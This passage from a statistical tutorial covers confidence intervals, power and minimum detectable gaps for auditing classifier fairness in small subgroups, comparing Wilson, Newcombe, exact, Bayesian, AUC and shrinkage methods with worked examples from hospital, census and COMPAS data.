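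The chance of a zero-width interval depends mainly on the score's expected number of errors in the group, not on the group's size. If errors are rare and the expected number is $k$, a sample contains none with probability about $e^{-k}$, which is 61% when $k$ is 0.5 and 5% when $k$ is 3. A group of 200 can therefore have the same problem as a group of ten if the score's error rate there is low enough.

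### How often these intervals miss

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated text classifiers with known performance. With a true sensitivity of 0.95 and 20 positive cases, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 66% of the time. With ten cases, coverage fell to 38%. Zero-width intervals explain nearly all of the shortfall. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 finds all ten cases in 60% of samples, and every bootstrap resample then gives a sensitivity of 1, so the interval excludes the true value. The bias-corrected (BCa) bootstrap did better, but its coverage was still too low with fewer than 75 cases at that sensitivity.

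The failure is less severe when performance is further from perfect. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated 10,000 test sets at each of several sizes for each of 19 models on each of 12 image classification tasks. For accuracy with ten images, median coverage was 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. Above about 25 images, the bootstrap was nearly as good as the best formula. The exceptions were mostly tasks with unbalanced classes. With 50 images, every case of very poor coverage for accuracy came from an unbalanced data set.

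An older study of demographic subgroups, *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), shows most clearly how much the measure matters. It used a large simulated population with heart disease risk scores and 96,229 real hospital admissions of people with diabetes. The study treated each subgroup's performance in the full data as the truth, drew much smaller samples, and checked how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained it. The positive predictive value in the table is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

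| Measure | Coverage, simulated heart data | Coverage, diabetes data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 92% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 83% | 58% |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 53% |

The AUC intervals remained reliable because an AUC averages over many pairs of people, so its bootstrap replicates take many values. The false positive rate depends on a count of false positives, so its replicates take few values in a small group. In the heart data, Miller and colleagues set the threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 1%. If a group with that true rate has 50 people without the outcome, 61% of samples will contain no false positives. Every bootstrap replicate of such a sample also has a rate of zero, so the interval misses the true rate, and coverage will be about 39%.

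Their results for the diabetes data fit this explanation. Widening the interval to the full range of the replicates raised coverage of the false positive rate from 58% to only 59%. In the other 41% of cases, the true value lay outside that range. These percentages are averages over subgroups of very different sizes, so coverage in the smallest subgroups was probably lower.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* compares intervals on US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a high income. The measure is statistical parity, a group's rate of positive predictions minus everyone else's. The last column gives a Bayesian interval, explained below.

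| People in the group | Large-sample formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

For the group of two, the model evidently predicted a high income for neither person. From this, the large-sample formula and the bootstrap both gave a significant disparity with an interval about one percentage point wide. The two methods' limits are close for this group but differ by 3 to 7 percentage points for the group of 12, although *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* describes the bootstrap intervals as closely tracking the large-sample ones even in small groups. The formula's lower limit of −0.271 for the group of 12 is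 impossible, because everyone else's rate was about 0.20 and the group's rate would have to be negative.

### The Wilson interval

For a single proportion, the usual replacement is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The textbook interval calculates the standard error from the observed proportion $\hat p$, and that standard error is zero when $\hat p$ is 0 or 1. Wilson's method instead tries every possible true value $p$, calculates the standard error that this value would imply, and keeps the values for which

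$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with $z$ = 1.96. Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the limits:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The centre of the interval is the proportion the auditor would get after adding about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. In 1998, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a simpler version that adds exactly two of each and then applies the textbook formula. The table compares the methods, including the exact interval described below, for group C and the hospital's group B.

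| Method | 8 flagged out of 8 | 25 flagged out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 to 1 | 0.475 to 0.775 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1 to 1 | 0.475 to 0.775 |
| Wilson | 0.676 to 1 | 0.470 to 0.758 |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.623 to 1.044 | 0.470 to 0.758 |
| Exact | 0.631 to 1 | 0.458 to 0.773 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.664 to 0.997 | 0.469 to 0.758 |

The choice of method changes the interval's limits by less than two percentage points when a group has 40 cases, but when it has eight, only some methods give a usable interval.

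In simulations by André and colleagues, Wilson intervals had median coverage of about 95% with ten images. They were no wider than the bootstrap intervals they outperformed, but their typical width was still about 0.5. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, reports coverage near 95% even with one attempt per task. One success in one attempt gives a Wilson interval of 0.21 to 1, which is valid but too wide to be of much use to an auditor.

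Coverage can average near 95% and still be lower for some groups. With ten people there are only 11 possible results, so coverage changes abruptly as the true value changes. The lowest coverage Anglin found for Wilson intervals was 89%, with 11 cases and a true value of 0.95. For a true false positive rate of 1% and a group of 50 people, the Wilson interval's coverage is 91%, which is far better than the bootstrap's 39% but still below the 95% target.

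### Newcombe's interval for the gap

An auditor needs an interval for the difference between two proportions, and comparing two Wilson intervals by eye would bring back the overlap problem. Robert Newcombe's method from 1998 combines them properly. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper Wilson limits for each group. The interval for the gap $\hat\Delta = \hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B$ is

$$\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(\hat\theta_A - l_A)^2 + (u_B - \hat\theta_B)^2} \quad \text{to} \quad \hat\Delta + \sqrt{(u_A - \hat\theta_A)^2 + (\hat\theta_B - l_B)^2}$$

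The true gap is smaller than the observed one if group A's true sensitivity is lower than observed or group B's is higher. The gap's lower limit therefore uses the distance from A's observed sensitivity down to A's lower limit and the distance from B's observed sensitivity up to B's upper limit. In the textbook interval, both distances are 1.96 standard errors.

For the hospital:

1. The Wilson limits are 0.751 and 0.841 for group A, and 0.470 and 0.758 for group B.
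2. For the lower limit, the distances are 0.800 − 0.751 = 0.049 and 0.758 − 0.625 = 0.133. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.141.
3. For the upper limit, the distances are 0.041 and 0.155, which combine to 0.160.
4. The interval is 0.034 to 0.335.

The textbook interval was 0.018 to 0.332, close to Newcombe's, but a small difference can still change a verdict. If the score had flagged 26 people in group B, the textbook interval would have been −0.005 to 0.305 and Newcombe's would have been 0.012 to 0.310. Only the textbook interval would have included zero. An auditor should choose the method before seeing the data and not treat either verdict as firm.

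For group C, Newcombe's method gives an interval of −0.249 to 0.127, while the bootstrap gave −0.245 to −0.155. Newcombe's interval is wider because eight successes out of eight are compatible with a sensitivity well below group A's.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using large-sample intervals, which rely on the bell-curve approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), for language models tested on small sets of questions. They simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% large-sample intervals for one model contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For the difference between two models, coverage was also far below target on small test sets. They describe Newcombe's interval as better but harder to implement, and do not report its coverage. However, once the two Wilson intervals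 are known, it takes only the two lines of arithmetic above.

### Exact intervals and tests

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell curve. If the score flags $x$ people out of $n$, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

When the score flags everyone, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is $0.025^{1/n}$, which is 0.631 for eight people.

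Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every true value and every sample size. This guarantee makes the interval wider. Counts are whole numbers, so the tail probabilities usually cannot equal 2.5% at the true value and must fall below it instead. With ten cases and a true sensitivity of 0.95, coverage is 99%, compared with 91% for Wilson. André and colleagues found consistent overcoverage, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson for this reason. The exact interval is a sensible choice when someone needs a guarantee, for example to support a claim that sensitivity is above a required minimum.

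Fisher's exact test is a similar method for comparing two groups. It holds the total number of people flagged fixed and calculates how often chance alone would produce a split between the groups at least as improbable as the observed one. For the hospital, the p-value is 0.024, twice the 0.012 from the pooled bell-curve test. For groups A and C, it is 0.36, which confirms that the significant bootstrap result was spurious.

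Fisher's test is conservative too, especially with few people. Collecting all the values it would not reject gives an interval for the odds ratio, not for the gap. (A group's odds are the number of people flagged divided by the number missed.) Newcombe's interval and Fisher's p-value can therefore lead to different conclusions when a result is close to the significance threshold.

### Bayesian intervals and the prior

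A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst assumed about the unknown quantities before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside this interval, whereas an ordinary confidence interval cannot be interpreted this way.

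The version in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* divides people into four cells. For sensitivity, these are flagged and missed cases in each of the two groups. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of proportions that add up to one. The default is flat, with a value of 1 for each cell, and it has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each. The procedure is:

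1. Add 1 to each of the four counts. For the hospital, this gives 241, 61, 26 and 16.
2. Draw four proportions from the Dirichlet distribution with those values.
3. Calculate each group's sensitivity from the drawn proportions, and subtract.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For a gap between two proportions, the analyst can skip the Dirichlet distribution. The same posterior results from drawing the two sensitivities independently from beta distributions:

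$$\theta_A \sim \text{Beta}(241, 61) \qquad \theta_B \sim \text{Beta}(26, 16)$$

The hospital's interval is about 0.032 to 0.335, almost the same as Newcombe's.

With a small group, the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the score flags five of the ten people with the outcome in a small group, and 240 of the 300 in group A. An auditor who thinks most groups resemble group A could use a prior equivalent to having already seen ten such people, eight of them flagged, or 30 people, 24 of them flagged.

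| Prior for the small group | Interval for its sensitivity | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.03 to 0.57 |
| Worth 10 people at 0.80 | 0.43 to 0.84 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| Worth 30 people at 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.85 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

All three rows use the same data, but the result indicates a gap with the flat prior and is inconclusive with the other two. If the group had 400 people with 200 flagged, the interval for its sensitivity would be 0.45 to 0.55 with the flat prior and 0.47 to 0.57 with the strongest one.

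The census example shows the same sensitivity to the prior. When *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* replaced the flat prior with priors built from the training data, the upper limit for the group of two fell from 0.488 to between 0.000 and 0.037. For the group of 210, no limit moved by more than about one percentage point. Training data may be a poor guide to a group on which the model performs badly, so an audit that uses such a prior should also report the flat-prior result.

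Even the flat prior is an assumption, because it makes a sensitivity of 0.05 as plausible in advance as one of 0.85. It also pulls estimates towards one half. In the group of two, the interval it produced excluded the observed gap of about −0.198, since its lower limit was −0.190.

Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals had excellent coverage at every sample size. In their main simulations, however, they drew the true performance values from the same flat distribution they used as the prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they drew the true values from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as that of the large-sample intervals, but large-sample intervals have poor coverage when samples are small.

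### A test with two regimes

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* combines these methods into a single rule. If all four cell counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the large-sample interval and test. If any count is below 30, the auditor uses the Bayesian interval and declares a disparity when that interval excludes zero. The rule rightly depends on the cell counts rather than the group size. The hospital's counts are 240, 60, 25 and 15, so the auditor would use the Bayesian interval even though the group has 340 people.

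The cut-off of 30 is a convention, but the results are not sensitive to it. The procedure detected 1,097 disparities across all subgroups in 20 random divisions of the census data with a cut-off of 30, and 1,098 with a cut-off of ten. Lowering the cut-off to one, which applies the large-sample test to almost every group, raised the total to 1,159. The 62 extra detections are probably mostly false alarms of the kind seen in the group of two, although the true disparities in real data are unknown.

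For sensitivity and false positive rates, an auditor could just as well use Newcombe's interval at every size. It converges to the textbook interval as the counts grow, so the auditor doesn't need to switch between the two.

### AUC with few cases

The standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC comes from a 1988 paper by Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues. For each of the $m$ people with the outcome, let $V_i$ be the share of people without it who score lower. For each of the $n$ people without the outcome, let $W_j$ be the share of people with it who score higher. Ties count as half. The average of either set is the AUC, and its variance is

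$$SE^2 = \frac{s_V^2}{m} + \frac{s_W^2}{n}$$

where $s_V^2$ and $s_W^2$ are the sample variances of the two sets. For two demographic groups, the variances add, as they do for sensitivity.

With few cases, the first term is estimated from only a few values. For example, a group might have five cases and 20 other people, with four of the cases scoring above all 20 and the fifth scoring above 16 of them. The AUC is then 0.96 and the standard error is 0.044, so the interval is 0.87 to 1.05, which extends past the highest possible value. If the fifth case also scored above all 20, each $V_i$ and $W_j$ would be 1, the variance would be zero, and the interval would shrink to a point. With a single case, $s_V^2$ cannot be calculated.

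A partial remedy is to compute the interval on the logit scale, $\log\frac{AUC}{1-AUC}$, where the standard error is $SE/[AUC(1-AUC)]$, and convert the limits back. This keeps the interval between 0 and 1, but it fails when the AUC is 1 because the logit is infinite. In the simulations of *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022), the method had coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 people for one AUC and 56 in total for the difference between two AUCs.

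Newcombe also devised a method for the AUC, which works like Wilson's. It expresses the variance as a function of the true AUC, $\theta$, and keeps every value of $\theta$ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one:

$$SE^2(\theta) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{mn}\left[2N - 1 - \frac{3(N-1)}{(2-\theta)(1+\theta)}\right], \qquad N = \frac{m+n}{2}$$

A computer finds the two limits by trial and error. The interval has a positive width even when the score separates the groups perfectly.

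| Method | AUC of 0.96 | AUC of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong | 0.87 to 1.05 | 1 to 1 |
| DeLong on the logit scale | 0.72 to 0.996 | undefined |
| Newcombe | 0.70 to 0.995 | 0.76 to 1 |

The bootstrap is also unreliable for very small groups. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) found that bootstrap intervals for the AUC of credit scores were too narrow with 20 or fewer defaulters. Intervals based on a normal approximation did better, working reasonably well with about ten defaulters but not necessarily with five. This is consistent with the good AUC coverage that Miller and colleagues reported, because their averages include larger subgroups.

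### Several records from one person

When people contribute several records each, the number of people limits the precision. Anglin simulated data from 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts per person and a correlation of about 0.11 between results for the same person. Agresti–Coull intervals that treated every text as independent contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

The repair is to put a smaller, effective number of records into the formula:

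$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (r-1)\rho}\left(\frac{1.96}{t}\right)^2$$

The denominator is the same variance factor as in the bootstrap for repeated records, where $r$ is the number of records per person, and $t$ is the multiplier from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. In the simulation with 20 people, coverage was 93.0% with the first factor alone and 94.7% with both.

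Suppose again that group B's 40 cases came from 20 patients with two admissions each and a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is 23, and Newcombe's interval widens from [0.034, 0.335] to about [0.003, 0.380]. The correlation is hard to estimate from so few patients, so the wider interval is only as reliable as the guess of 0.5.

### Choosing an interval

The toolbox *meval*, which Sutariya and Petersen released in December 2025, applies fixed rules for each group's own interval:

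- For accuracy, sensitivity and other proportions, it uses the Wilson interval.
- For AUC, it uses DeLong's method, but switches to Newcombe's if the group has 50 or fewer samples or if the AUC is exactly 1.
- For any other measure, it uses the percentile bootstrap, which is also available as an option for the first two. If a measure needs people both with and without the outcome and there are few samples, it stratifies the bootstrap.

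These are good defaults with two weak points. The AUC rule uses the group's total size, so a group of 400 with five cases would still get DeLong's interval. The 2009 results suggest that the rule should instead use the number of cases or non-cases, whichever is smaller. The defaults also offer only the plain bootstrap for measures such as the F1 score, where it does poorly. When Anglin simulated 30 to 100 texts with 10% positives, bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary text to each of the four cells (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost every condition.

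The table combines these rules with the coverage evidence. The cut-offs for AUC are approximate.

| Measure | Count | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, false positive rate or positive predictive value in one group | Any | Wilson, or exact if a guarantee is needed |
| Gap in one of these | Any | Newcombe |
| Gap in one of these | At least 30 in all four cells | Textbook and bootstrap also adequate |
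| AUC | More than 20 people in the smaller class | DeLong or bootstrap |
| AUC | 10 to 20 in the smaller class | DeLong on the logit scale |
| AUC | Fewer than 10, or perfect separation | Newcombe's AUC method |
| F1 | Small samples | Bootstrap with one imaginary person per cell |

The evidence is strongest for a single proportion between about 0.05 and 0.95. Anglin did not test proportions outside that range, although medical thresholds often produce false positive rates of 1% or less.

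There is less evidence on intervals for gaps. Most of these simulations measured coverage for one group's performance, and Bowyer and colleagues compared two models on test sets of equal size, not a small group with a large one. If group A is very large, its sensitivity is known almost exactly, so Newcombe's interval for the gap has nearly the same coverage as the Wilson interval for group B. When both groups are small, the coverage of the gap interval can't be inferred from the coverage for one group.

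The evidence is weakest for gaps in AUC between groups with fewer than ten cases. An auditor can combine Newcombe's AUC intervals for the two groups with the same square-root rule used for proportions, but should simulate groups of the actual size to check the coverage before relying on the result.

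## The smallest gap a small group can reveal

A valid interval can still be too wide to support a conclusion. An auditor can calculate in advance how large a gap must be for the audit to have a good chance of finding it. The same calculation helps the auditor interpret a gap that turns out not to be significant. The figures below are for a fixed score and a single comparison, and correcting for many comparisons would make all of them larger.

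### Power and the minimum detectable gap

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a gap of a given size really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the true gap is $\Delta$, a positive number. Over repeated studies, the observed gap varies around $\Delta$ in a bell curve whose standard deviation is the standard error, $SE$.
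2. The result is significant if the observed gap exceeds $1.96\,SE$. (It can also be significant in the wrong direction, but this is rare unless $\Delta$ is very small.)
3. The probability of exceeding that cut-off is $\Phi(\Delta/SE - 1.96)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power. Since $\Phi(0.84) = 0.80$, the true gap must satisfy $\Delta/SE - 1.96 = 0.84$.

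The minimum detectable gap is therefore

$$\Delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE = 2.8\,SE$$

For the hospital, with a standard error of 0.080, this is 0.22. The table gives the power for other true gaps.

| True gap | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 24% |
| 0.15 | 47% |
| 0.20 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.30 | 96% |

Low power also distorts the gaps that reach significance. If the true gap were 0.05, the hospital would call it significant only when the observed gap exceeded 0.157 in either direction, more than three times the true size. About one in 20 of the significant results would have the wrong sign.

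The formula also gives the number of people an audit needs. If the reference group is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group, and its variance is $p(1-p)/n$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting a gap of 0.05 near a sensitivity of 0.80 requires about 500 group members with the outcome (7.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025). If the group's true sensitivity is 0.75, the variance is larger and the number rises to about 590. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many members.

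| True gap | Group members with the outcome | Total members, if 10% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3,140 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 126 | 1,260 |
| 0.20 | 31 | 310 |

Few audits have that many people in a narrowly defined group. Miller and colleagues estimate that non-Hispanic African American men aged 39 to 52 make up about 1.3% of the US population. An audit would need a representative sample of about 385,000 people to include 5,000 of them.

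### When no result could be significant

Some groups are so small that even the most extreme result would not be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates how many members of a group must receive a negative (unfavourable) prediction before its test finds a significant disadvantage at the 5% level, given the group's size and the model's overall rate of negative predictions.

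| Overall share predicted negative | Group size | Negative predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

When 90% of people receive a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can establish any disadvantage, even if all of them are predicted negative. The group must be this large because its rate can be at most ten percentage points above the overall rate. If all $n$ members receive negative predictions, the Bayesian interval with a flat prior has a lower limit of $0.025^{1/(n+1)}$, which first exceeds 0.90 at $n = 35$.

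Sensitivity has a similar limit. Against a reference sensitivity of 0.80, a group needs at least 16 cases before the same interval can show that a score works better for it, and with exactly 16 the score must flag all of them. Group C had only eight cases, so no result could have shown that the score worked better for it.

A test can still have low power when the gap is above the limit. In a group of ten, six negative predictions are enough to reveal a gap when the overall rate is 30%. But the group's true rate would have to be about 67%, more than double the overall rate, to give an 80% chance of seeing six or more.

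### Group sizes in education and health audits

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, simulated groups of different sizes with a true gap of zero and ran each combination of settings 100 times. In a data set of 10,000 students, 30% of whom had the outcome, the middle 90% of the gaps in false positive rate spanned 0.29 for a group of ten and 0.05 for a group of 500.

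Their own figures suggest that the share of students with the outcome affects this variability, although they concluded that it made little difference. For a group of ten, the range for the false positive rate gap was 0.23 wide when 5% had the outcome and 0.34 wide when 40% did, because fewer students without the outcome were left to calculate the rate from. The effect on the false negative rate (one minus sensitivity) was far larger. Its gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.902 for a group of ten when 5% had the outcome.

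Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a framework for auditing clinical risk models, print a minimum detectable gap next to each observed one. They tested the framework on synthetic patients with 16 diseases, whom they divided in 15 ways, for example by race, age or insurance. For each division they took the largest gap in sensitivity or false positive rate between any two groups, and set it against

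$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group and 0.30 is an assumed rate. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the diseases.

| Patients divided by | Largest gap | Cases in smallest group | Detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance together | 0.703 | 3 | 1.02 | not tested |
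| Neighbourhood deprivation | 0.542 | 7 | 0.67 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The combination of race and insurance has the largest gap but almost no evidence to support it. Its smallest detectable gap is above 1, and two rates cannot differ by more than 1.

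Roy and colleagues also divide each observed gap by its detectable gap. This ratio predicted the number of diseases with significant gaps better than the gap alone did (a rank correlation of 0.78, against 0.56). The improvement largely follows from how the ratio is defined, because the detectable gap is 2.8 standard errors, so the ratio is roughly the test statistic divided by 2.8.

They treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of too little power, but such a gap can still be significant. To be significant, a gap needs to be only 1.96 standard errors, or 70% of the detectable gap, and the hospital's gap of 0.175 is 78% of its detectable gap. In seven of the 15 divisions, the average gap was below the detectable gap but significant for all 16 diseases. The formula also overstates the detectable gap. It gives both groups the size of the smallest one, and its case counts appear to come from one simulated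 cohort, although the significance tests pooled three. The detectable gap is therefore more useful for describing what an audit could have found than for judging its results.

### Why a non-significant gap is not evidence of equality

If the hospital's true gap were 0.10, its audit would miss it about three times out of four, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence against a gap of that size. The age comparison in the *KAISEN* results has the same problem. The gap of 0.113 was not significant for any disease, but that audit could not reliably detect gaps much smaller than 0.33. Roy and colleagues conclude that the audit cannot distinguish an absence of disparity from a lack of resolution.

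In a less extreme case from real data, Choi and colleagues trained a model to predict which university students would graduate. The false positive rate was 0.679 for women and 0.616 for men, a gap of 0.063 with a 95% interval of −0.028 to 0.153. The interval implies a standard error of 0.046 and a detectable gap of 0.13, about twice the observed one. The data are compatible both with no gap and with one of 15 percentage points. *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026), a journal version of the study, recommends intervals over p-values and advises against simply declaring bias present or absent.

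Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, interpreted a null result with the same caution. They detected no variation in the false negative rate across 32 groups of hospital patients. Because the intervals were so wide, they concluded that the samples were too small, not that the model performed equally well for everyone.

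Analysts sometimes follow a null result by calculating the test's power to detect the gap they observed, which adds no information because that power depends only on the p-value. A gap with a p-value of 0.05, for example, always has an "observed power" of 50%. A power calculation is useful only for a gap chosen because it would matter in practice.

### Testing against a stated tolerance

To support a claim about the size of a gap, an auditor has to state a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. Many audits already use one, often 0.10, but compare it only with the observed gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* shows how unstable this comparison can be by repeating an audit on 20 random divisions of data from COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. For one small group, the observed gap was beyond 0.10 in roughly half of the divisions. In census data, by contrast,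 a large group's gap was within the tolerance but clearly different from zero.

Comparing the tolerance $\delta$ with an interval takes account of the noise. Each of the following claims has an error rate of at most 5% if the auditor uses a 90% interval:

- The gap exceeds $\delta$ if the whole interval lies above $\delta$.
- The gap is smaller than $\delta$, in either direction, if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

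If neither condition holds, the result is inconclusive. The confidence level is 90% because each claim is based on one-sided tests, with 5% in each tail.

The hospital's 90% interval is 0.175 ± 1.645 × 0.080, or 0.044 to 0.306. The hospital can claim that the gap exceeds 0.03, but not that it exceeds 0.05. It can also claim that the gap is smaller than 0.35, but that bound is too large to be reassuring. The audit is inconclusive for any tolerance between 0.044 and 0.306.

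Both claims need a lot of data. For an 80% chance of showing that a gap exceeds the tolerance, the true gap must be about 2.5 standard errors larger than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the true gap at the hospital would have to be about 0.25. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero, the tolerance must be about 2.9 standard errors. If both groups had a true sensitivity of 0.80, the hospital could expect to show only that the gap was smaller than 0.20. Showing equivalence with a tolerance of 0.05 would require about 550 cases in the small group, even if the reference group were very large.

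*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops a test for whether a gap exceeds a tolerance in a direction chosen beforehand. It uses empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume that individual results follow a bell curve. For each candidate gap, the method weights people as evenly as possible while making the weighted gap equal the candidate. The more uneven the weights, the less compatible the data are with that gap. The test then compares the most compatible gap within the tolerance with the most compatible gap overall. In large samples, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the true gap equals the tolerance, and almost never if the true gap is well below it.

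Tang and colleagues applied the test to the positive predictive value of COMPAS, the share of people labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend. This share was higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. The lower bound for the difference was 2.51 percentage points at the 90% level, which is enough to establish a breach of a one-point tolerance but not of a three-point one. They report that both conclusions also hold at the 95% level.

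However, the bound treats the value for Caucasian defendants as known exactly. In the counts published by ProPublica, the news organisation that released the data, 1,369 of 2,174 African-American defendants labelled high-risk reoffended, as did 505 of 854 Caucasian ones. The gap is 3.8 points. A textbook calculation that includes only the African-American group's sampling error also gives a 90% lower bound of 2.5 points. Adding the Caucasian group's error lowers that bound to 1.3 points and gives a 95% lower bound of 0.6. The gap then exceeds the one-point tolerance at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

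Tang and colleagues also propose two screening tests for auditors who worry more about missing a violation than about a false alarm. At the settings in their simulations, the more sensitive test raises a false alarm about 13% of the time in large samples when the gap equals the tolerance. Both tests also compare two random halves of the same group, and this comparison raises an alarm about 5% of the time even if the gap is zero. Tang and colleagues say an alarm from these tests is not a formal finding of a violation.

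### Borrowing information from other groups

An auditor cannot always enlarge a small group, and Choi and colleagues warn that collecting more data from marginalised people can expose them to more surveillance. Pooling uses the data from other groups instead. Its simplest form is shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all groups. In the empirical Bayes version, the adjusted estimate for group $g$ is

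$$\tilde\theta_g = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_g^2}\,(\hat\theta_g - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average performance and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true performance between groups. The analyst estimates both from the data. A group with a large standard error moves most of the way to the average, and a group with a small one hardly moves. The older James–Stein estimator pulls every group by the same proportion.

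Suppose the hospital has many groups, whose sensitivities average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Group B's multiplier is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.00586) = 0.30, so its estimate moves from 0.625 to 0.73. Group A stays at about 0.80, and the gap between them falls from 0.175 to 0.06. With 400 cases and the same observed sensitivity, group B's estimate would move only to 0.65.

Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, pulls a group towards others that share some of its characteristics. The observed value for a group of older Hispanic women, for example, is combined with what the data show about older patients, Hispanic patients and women. The model predicts each group's performance from a set of features $\phi_g$:

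$$\theta_g = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot \phi_g$$

The features include an indicator for each race, age band and gender, another for each full combination of the three, and averages such as the number of previous hospital visits. The analyst chooses the coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{SE_g^2}\left(\beta_0 + \beta\cdot\phi_g - \hat\theta_g\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

The first term keeps the predictions close to the observed values, especially for groups whose values are measured precisely. The second penalises large coefficients. With $\lambda = 0$, each group keeps its own estimate, and with a very large $\lambda$, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They also need a special bootstrap for the intervals, because ordinary intervals are too narrow when the estimates are deliberately biased.

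They tested the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. A model predicted readmission within 30 days, and they treated its performance on 73,988 admissions as the truth. They then drew 20 evaluation sets of 5,000 admissions, divided each into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and estimated six measures, including AUC and the false positive and false negative rates. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and James–Stein all had much smaller average errors than estimates from each group's data alone, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three methods performed about equally well.

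The intervals from structured regression had coverage close to the intended level and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing the intervals by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data, and it would lower the hospital's detectable gap from 0.22 to 0.18. The standard intervals in this comparison already pooled some information by assuming that the variance per person was the same in every group. When Herlihy and colleagues estimated each group's variance separately, coverage fell well below the intended level. Sharing only the variance is therefore a useful compromise, since it does not change the performance estimates.

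The model-based metrics of Miller and colleagues, from 2021, pool the scores instead of the performance values:

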